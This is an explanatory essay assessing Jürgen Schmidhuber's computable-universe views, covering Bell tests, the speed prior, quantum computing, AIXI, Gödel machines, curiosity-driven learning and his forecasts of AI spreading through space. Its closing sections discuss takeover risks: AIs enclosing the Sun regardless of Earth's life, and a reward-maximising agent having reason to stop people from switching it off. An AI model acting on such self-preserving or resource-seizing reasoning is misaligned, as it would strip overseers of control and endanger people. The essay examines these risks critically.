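The schedule of rounds must be hard to predict. If the odd rounds were for learning and the even rounds for signalling, Bob might settle on a program that is right in every odd round and wrong in every even one. Alice and Bob therefore use a schedule that looks random to any process within the time limit, meaning that no such process could win unlimited money by betting on it. A program with somewhat more time can generate this schedule, so they do not need true randomness. If Bob needed a million rounds of one microsecond each, the message would take a second, and it would arrive before a light signal if Alice were more than 300,000 kilometres away.

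For the time limit, Bendersky and colleagues point to a physical bound on computing speed, about 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a kilogram of matter. That bound applies to computers inside our universe, not to the computer that runs it. The speed prior partly makes up for this by making slow rules improbable, so a generous guess at the limit would probably be right. Bendersky and colleagues do not discuss Schmidhuber, so applying their theorem to his universe is an inference from their work. If that inference is sound, physicists who discovered the nonlocal generator he urges them to look for could use it to signal faster than light.

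This conflicts with relativity but not with any measurement. The theorem sets no limit on how long Bob needs to learn the rule, and against a well-designed 100-bit generator he might have to try an astronomical number of programs. The fact that nobody has received such a signal is therefore not evidence against a hidden rule.

### What does it cost to give up independence?

The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's choices are independent tosses of a fair coin. Schmidhuber rejects this assumption because, in a computed universe, the program that computes the particles also computes the coins and the people who toss them. Bell himself knew that deterministic universes with deterministic observers fit all the observations, as Schmidhuber (2013) points out in *In the beginning was the code*, the transcript of a talk from November 2012.

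This position is called superdeterminism. It holds that experimenters' choices and the particles they measure are correlated through a common past, which makes prearranged answers sufficient again. Any set of prearranged answers fails for at least one of the four combinations of choices. That combination comes up 25% of the time if the choices are independent, but if it comes up only about 15% of the time, the score rises to about 85%. Bob's result no longer depends on Alice's choice, so learning his rule would not let her send him a signal.

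But the same reply could be used to explain away almost any experimental result. If the random draw that assigns patients to treatment in a drug trial could be correlated with their health, a successful trial wouldn't show that the drug works. A superdeterminist has to explain why such correlations produce exactly the results that quantum theory predicts in Bell experiments but don't ruin other experiments. Determinism alone doesn't explain this, because an ordinary pseudorandom generator is deterministic and its outputs are still independent for practical purposes.

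In 2018 physicists used the colour of light from distant quasars to choose the measurements in a Bell test, and the results still exceeded Bell's limit. The nearer quasar had emitted its light almost 8 billion years earlier, so any common cause of the choices and the results would have to be older than that. A program that starts at the big bang could contain such a cause, but it would have to preserve the correlation from the early universe to the detectors. By Schmidhuber's standard, the code for this adds to the program's length. Nobody has written a short program that does it, so it is not yet clear that the speed prior favours superdeterminism.

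Stefan Wolf, a computer scientist in Lugano, connects the independence of experimenters' choices to computability. In *An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017), he argues from Bell correlations that either computations beyond a Turing machine are physically impossible or a single photon can perform them. If experimenters can make incomputable choices, the particles must be able to produce incomputable results. Schmidhuber can consistently deny that either is possible, but he cannot hold that the particles' results are computable while giving experimenters a source of true randomness.

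### Will large quantum computers work?

The equation that governs electrons and atomic nuclei is in general too complicated to solve for more than a few electrons. Quantum Frontiers' *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025) recounts that this led the physicist Richard Feynman to propose using a quantum machine for quantum problems. A full description of n qubits, the units of such a machine, can require 2^n numbers, called amplitudes. For 300 qubits, that is about 2 × 10^90. Quantum algorithms make the amplitudes interfere so that wrong answers tend to cancel out. One such algorithm would factor large numbers quickly and so break widely used codes.

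An ordinary computer would need exponentially growing resources to simulate this interference directly. The speed prior halves a universe's weight each time its running time doubles, so Schmidhuber predicts that large-scale quantum computation will not work well.

In his 2012 talk, Schmidhuber said that he had first made the prediction about quantum computers a dozen years earlier. His 2000 report lists predictions about particle decay, entangled particles and the universe's duration, but not quantum computers. Marchal's *Re: colt*, a mailing-list post of 13 August 2002, quotes an abstract by Schmidhuber that does include the prediction. *The New AI* repeats it in 2003, citing the 2000 report for the predictions about the universe's duration and randomness but not for this one.

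As evidence, Schmidhuber said in the talk that 15 was still the largest number a quantum computer had factored, and concluded, "Quantum computation is sexy, but dead." But *Nature Photonics* had published a factorisation of 21 three weeks earlier, and another group had reported factoring 143 that spring with a different quantum method. These demonstrations used simplifications that would not work for large numbers, so the largest number factored was a poor measure of progress.

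Error correction is a better measure, because a long computation is impossible unless many unreliable physical qubits can together form a reliable "logical" one. In December 2024, Google researchers published an experiment in which the error rate of a logical qubit fell by about half each time they enlarged the error-correcting code. Their largest version used 101 physical qubits and preserved information more than twice as long as its best physical qubit. In November 2025, the company Quantinuum reported 48 error-corrected logical qubits on a 98-qubit machine. Neither result is a large-scale computation, but both are hard to reconcile with calling quantum computing "dead".

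Schmidhuber also stated the prediction more narrowly in an undated lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*. He allows that machines for simulating quantum systems may work well, and so may adiabatic machines, which change slowly from an easy problem to a hard one. He still expects universal, code-breaking machines to fail. This distinction is difficult to maintain because Dorit Aharonov and colleagues proved in 2004 that an ideal adiabatic machine can efficiently do anything a universal quantum computer can, including break codes.

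In *So You Think Quantum Computing Is Bunk?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies to a commenter with a similar view. He argues that if the usual interference effects occur, quantum computing is possible, since it is conceptually a double-slit experiment with many interacting particles. Schmidhuber's prediction therefore implies that quantum theory, or at least its usual interference effects, must fail somewhere between today's experiments and a large quantum computer, but Schmidhuber does not say where.

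The prediction also depends on what kind of computer runs the universe. Changing the universal machine adds only a fixed number of bits to a program's length, but it can greatly change the running time. As far as anyone knows, some tasks that take exponential time on an ordinary computer are fast on a quantum one. *Efficient Induction*, a blog post on priors that favour efficient computation, proposes replacing ordinary circuits with quantum circuits for this reason. If the Great Programmer had a quantum computer, a speed prior would give no reason to expect our own quantum computers to fail.

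The failure of quantum computing would not show that Schmidhuber was right either. Leonid Levin, whose search method underlies FAST, doubts quantum factoring on physical grounds, because it relies on extremely precise amplitudes for exponentially many states. The mathematician Gil Kalai also thinks that quantum computers are impossible. But he concludes in *Quantum Computers, Predictability, and Free Will* (2022) that the future of complex quantum systems is unpredictable, even in terms of probabilities, whereas Schmidhuber expects a short program to determine that future.

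A quantum computer that reliably factored numbers of several hundred digits would be strong evidence against his prediction, but a new quantum algorithm would not be until a machine ran it. The best test numbers would be ones whose factors nobody had known, such as hard cases taken from the digits of pi. If people had made a number by multiplying two primes, the universe's program would already have computed the answer and could in principle supply it without quantum computation. The result would not rule out a fast factoring method for ordinary computers, which nobody has proved impossible. It would also count only against a fast program for our universe, because a short, slow program could compute every amplitude, and quantum computers would work inside that universe.

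## How does a computable universe lead to his view of intelligence?

Minds can learn only in a world that has a short description. Suppose a creature knows the whole past of its world and wants to predict the next 1,000 bits. The counting argument that shows most strings are incompressible applies here too, so almost no continuation has a program much shorter than itself, even if the program can read the entire past. In most possible worlds, therefore, the past is almost useless for predicting the future. Schmidhuber drew this conclusion in his 1997 essay, where learning means using earlier experience to improve later performance. Only the few regular universes allow learning, and some of those, such as one whose history is an endless row of commas, are too simple to contain a learner.

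A computable world can be impossible to learn if its program is mostly a long list of noise. Learning also doesn't require the world to have a short program, since a gambler can learn that a coin lands heads 99 times in 100 even if every toss is truly random. Successful learning in our world is therefore evidence that its laws are simple, but not that a short program generates its noise.

### Life and resurrection

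Schmidhuber also uses compression to explain how one creature recognises another as alive. Each creature is a stretch of the universe's history, and recognition means relating what one observes to what one already knows. The two stretches must therefore share information, meaning that a comparatively short program can compute one from the other. Life that shared no information with us would look like noise. Shared information is at most a condition for recognising life and cannot define it, because two salt crystals also share information.

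In the essay, Schmidhuber calls life after death a technological problem rather than a religious one. Someone would have to record a person's defining parameters, such as the connections between brain cells, and load them into a computer big enough to simulate the person in a virtual paradise. He admitted that neither the recording devices nor the computers existed yet, but he saw no fundamental reason why they never would.

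If the universe is computable, so is a brain, and some program could in principle reproduce everything a person does. This would also be true if brains were computable but the rest of nature were not. Neither assumption settles whether a simulation of someone who has died would *be* that person. Two computers could run the same record of them at once, and the two simulated people could then lead different lives, so they could not both be the person who died.

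### The ideal learner

A prior over universes can also serve as the initial beliefs of a learner that does not know which universe it is in. Hutter used the universal prior in this way to define AIXI, an ideal agent that acts to collect as much reward as possible. AIXI considers every world whose probabilities some program can approximate. It values a plan of action p by

V(p) = the sum over all worlds i of w_i × V_i(p),

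where V_i(p) is the total reward it can expect from the plan in world i, up to some time limit, and w_i is the weight of that world given everything observed so far. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, observes the result, adjusts the weights and plans again.

Suppose only two worlds are possible. In world A, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In world B, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives a reward of 10. If B's program is three bits longer than A's, A starts with eight times the weight. The expected reward from one pull is then 8/9 for the left lever and 10/9 for the right, so the agent tries the right lever even though it assigns world A a much higher probability. If it gets nothing, it rules out world B and pulls the left lever from then on.

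The worlds on AIXI's list may contain true randomness as long as its probabilities are computable, so the theory of ideal learning does not depend on Schmidhuber's view that the universe is deterministic. *The new AI is general and mathematically rigorous* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a variant called AIS that uses the speed prior. AIS does assume a deterministic universe, but its predictions are computable, unlike AIXI's.

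Schmidhuber's 2007 paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* presents AIXI as a yardstick for all intelligence, human or artificial. Hutter proved that AIXI's average reward approaches that of an agent that knows the true world from the start, provided that a single agent can achieve this in every world on the list. The list of all computable worlds doesn't meet that condition. It includes, for example, two worlds where the agent's first move is an irreversible choice between two doors, one leading to reward forever and the other to none. The worlds differ only in which door is which, so no agent can be sure of choosing correctly in both.

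### Programs that rewrite themselves

The 1997 essay already contains a learner that changes its own way of learning. It keeps a change made at time v only if reward has since come in faster than over its whole life:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v)) / (t − v),

where R(t) is the total reward up to time t. Suppose that a learner has collected 70 units by step 100 and made its only change at step 60. If it had 30 units at that point, it has since earned 1 unit per step, compared with 0.7 over its whole life, so the change survives. If it had 50 units, it has since earned only 0.5 per step, and it restores the old policy. When several changes have survived, each must mark a further acceleration.

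Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, introduced in 2003, changes its own code only after finding a proof that justifies the change. It starts with any problem-solving program and runs a proof-searching program alongside it. Its axioms describe its hardware, its own code, the available information about its environment and the reward it is to maximise. The proof search looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has a higher expected reward than continuing to search. The machine then runs the new program, which may replace any part of the old code, including the proof search.

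Such a rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms. Schmidhuber also claims that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans will not find one either. But people often adopt improvements that they have tested and cannot prove, and a machine that requires proof would have to reject them. In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he concedes that the search's fixed overhead makes it too slow for everyday problems. He says the best practical systems are neural networks that improve by small local steps and have very little theory behind them.

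### Curiosity and the search for the universe's program

Reward from outside can be rare, so Schmidhuber also rewards his agents for learning. His design has four parts. A compressor stores the agent's observations in as few bits as it can, and a learning algorithm improves the compressor. A third part measures the improvement and rewards the agent for it, and a reinforcement learner chooses actions that should bring more of this reward.

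Suppose an agent can watch any of three screens, each showing 1,000 bits. The first shows only zeros, which the agent already knows how to compress, so it learns nothing and gets no reward. The second shows coin tosses, which it cannot compress however long it studies them, so it again gets no reward. The third shows the binary digits of pi, which at first look like noise and take 1,000 bits to store. If the agent discovers a 200-bit program that prints them, it saves 800 bits and receives 800 units of reward, but only once. It then has to look for something new. Schmidhuber's first curious agents, in 1990, received reward for prediction errors, which would have kept them watching the coin tosses forever. In 1991 he changed the reward to the reduction in errors.

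He sees the history of science as the same process on a larger scale. Kepler compressed tables of planetary positions into ellipses. Newton covered planets and falling apples with one law, and Einstein accounted for most of the remaining deviations. The ultimate compression would be the program that computes the universe. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber argues that scientists must keep looking for this program until someone shows that it does not exist.

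The 1997 essay points out that no algorithm can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so physicists cannot expect to identify the most compact description of their universe or know when their search is over. A curious agent also doesn't need such a program to exist, because it gets the same reward for discovering simple laws whether the remaining noise is pseudorandom or truly random.

Schmidhuber also derives a kind of self-awareness from compression. The agent is present in everything it observes, so an efficient compressor will devote part of its network to representing the agent. When the agent uses that part to plan, it is thinking about itself, and Schmidhuber asks what is still missing for consciousness. Someone who doubts that a machine can have experiences would answer that feeling is missing, because the argument explains why a machine would represent itself but not why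 the representation would feel like anything.

### Is history converging on 2040?

Schmidhuber finds that each interval between major breakthroughs in computing has been about half as long as the one before. The first mechanical calculator dates from 1623, and Charles Babbage's design for a programmable computer followed about two centuries later. The theory of computation and the first working programmable machines came about a century after that, between 1931 and 1941, and the World Wide Web came another half century later, in 1990. If the intervals keep halving, to 25 years, 12.5 years and so on, they will add up to 50 years, and infinitely many breakthroughs will have occurred by 2040. He calls this moment the Omega point, a term he takes from the French priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

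He finds the same pattern in all of human history when he counts back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years:

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Approximate date | Some of the events he assigns to it |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 39,000 BC | Modern humans spread from Africa |
| 128 | 8200 BC | Agriculture and permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3100 BC | Writing |
| 32 | 500 BC | Greek science, philosophy and democracy |
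| 8 | 1400 | Guns, Western printing, voyages of exploration |
| 2 | 1880 | Combustion engines and cheap electricity |
| 1/2 | 2000 | Personal computers and the Web |

The paper contains the best objections to its own pattern. Schmidhuber admits that he would like to witness the Omega point and, since he was born in 1963, should perhaps not expect to live long past 2040. He also imagines a historian in 1525 who dates Western printing to 1444, the European rediscovery of America to 48 years later and the Reformation to 24 years after that. By the same reasoning, that historian would have expected history to converge in 1540.

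He also suggests that the acceleration may come from the way people remember. If a history book gives one chapter to the last 80 years, one to the 80 years before that, one to the preceding 160 and so on, the periods its chapters cover will tend to halve toward the present, whatever happened. Schmidhuber (2012) repeated both the pattern and this doubt in an update of the paper. The doubt seems to me strong enough to discount the date entirely, particularly since whoever makes such a list can choose the events. The next breakthrough also falls in different years on the two lists, 2015 on the computing list and 2020 on the list based on lifetimes.

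In *The New AI* (2003), Schmidhuber called the extrapolation a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking", but he was confident that any upheaval in 2015 would involve universal learning algorithms and searches like the Gödel machine's. AI did advance rapidly in the 2010s, but through neural networks of the kind he later described as having little theory behind them.

The forecast also relies on cheaper hardware. The 2007 paper assumes that computers get about 1,000 times faster per decade, that some will match a human brain by 2015, and that single machines will approach the power of all human brains combined between 2030 and 2040. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, an essay he wrote about ten years later, computers get only 10 times faster every five years, or 100 times per decade. If a machine equalled one brain in 2015, a successor would equal ten billion brains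 in about 2048 at the first rate, or 2065 at the second.

### From the Earth to the visible universe

Schmidhuber would be surprised if humans were the last step in the evolution of the universe. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he predicts that AIs will surpass people in almost every important way within a few decades and then notice that most resources are not on Earth. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. He expects AIs to use this energy to build self-replicating robot factories, and trillions of different AIs to compete in niches that we cannot imagine. Once they have built receivers in distant places, they could travel there by radio at the speed of light. He expects AIs to fill the visible universe within a few eons, defining one eon as the universe's present age of 13.8 billion years.

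His recent statements concern the first stage of this story. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) writes that self-improving software has become practical, but that full self-improvement also requires self-improving hardware in the physical world. The same month, he became chief scientific advisor to Sakana AI, a Tokyo company with a laboratory for self-improving AI. In the company's announcement, he says that the future of intelligence is "physical AI powered by World Models", meaning machines that learn to predict the effects of their actions. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes him as saying that only the speed of light and the available computing power limit self-improvement.

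None of this follows from the universe being computable. A computable world can contain minds that never leave their planet, or that destroy themselves first. The prediction that intelligence will spread through space rests on the economic argument that computing takes matter and energy, and competitors will go where these are. That argument would be just as plausible in a universe with true randomness. The spread of intelligence also faces a physical limit that Schmidhuber does not mention in the interview. In standard cosmology, the expansion of space is accelerating, so a signal sent today can only ever reach about 5% of the volume of the visible universe.

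If expansion is so likely, someone else might already have done it. As a boy, Schmidhuber wondered whether AIs were using all the starlight in the huge voids between galaxy clusters. He dropped the idea when he learned that gravity explains the voids. He then considered whether dark matter might be hidden civilisations, but that would not explain why our own galaxy still has visible stars. He now finds it plausible that we are the first within a few hundred million light years, which would make it all the more important to avoid a nuclear war.

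Schmidhuber also describes AI as a further step in the universe's growth in complexity. He cannot mean Kolmogorov complexity. If a short program computes the universe, that program and a step number are enough to specify the universe's state at that step, and even the number 10^60 takes only 200 bits. But the *time* a short program needs to produce such a state can grow greatly, and life and technology are plausibly patterns that take a long time to compute.

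A prior that penalises running time therefore makes this story less likely than Schmidhuber suggests, though it does not rule it out. This is my own inference, and he does not discuss the conflict in the interview. If filling the cosmos takes three more eons, the universe must reach four times its present age, and the speed prior's bound on the universe's duration puts the chance of that at 25% at most. The bound poses no difficulty for spreading through our own galaxy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so machines travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in 10 million years, less than a thousandth of an eon.

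In the same interview, Schmidhuber also says that the universe is "going to be a thousand times older" than it is now, but his own bound gives that a chance of about one in a thousand. He could drop this prediction and keep the rest of the story, but he cannot consistently assert both the prediction and the speed prior.

Whether a universe full of AIs would be good is a separate question. The Great Programmer's list includes worlds where intelligence flourishes and worlds where it dies out, without ranking them. The 1997 essay makes the same point about paradise, noting that lions and lambs cuddle in some continuations of our world, while lambs attack lions in others. More curious machines would mean more discoveries, but showing that these would make up for any harm to the people already here requires a moral argument that the mathematics does not supply.

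### Would expanding AIs leave humans alone?

Schmidhuber expects humans to enjoy "protection through lack of interest", at least in the long run. He thinks curious AIs will at first be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that produced them. Once they understand both, they will lose interest and turn to other AIs, which will have more to teach them. Under his theory of curiosity, an AI gets no further reward from watching humans when it can no longer improve its compression of their behaviour.

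Agents that are bored with something will leave it alone only if they don't want it for another purpose. Builders have little left to learn from gravel, but they still dig it up to build with. Schmidhuber's agents also pursue rewards other than discovery, and he himself says that they will need matter and energy.

The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacks the general argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), arguing that someone's wealth is no reason to expect a gift from them. He starts from the same ratio of two billion to one. If AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, they would lose about 0.000000045% of their energy by leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, would be $77.18, and Arnault does not send that amount to everyone who would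 like it.

The collectors could end life on Earth without touching it. AIs would also not find more attractive resources by going far away. *On eating the sun* (2025) points out that the Sun is eight light minutes away and contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. Most resources are indeed outside the biosphere, but the richest source nearby is the Sun, on which the biosphere depends.

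Yudkowsky's comparison does not prove that AIs would take the last of the sunlight. Leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would sacrifice very little energy, so an AI that cared even slightly about life on Earth would have reason to leave one, just as some rich people give money to strangers. But this protection would depend on the AI's concern, which Schmidhuber's argument assumes will fade. The trillions of competing AIs he envisions would make humans less safe, since all of them would have to hold back, or the rest would have to restrain any that did not.

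The danger could also begin long before AIs reach space. Schmidhuber notes that his ideal agents maximise reward over their remaining lifespan, taking into account that they may be able to extend it. If such an agent expected more reward from continuing to run, it would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it had little interest in them.
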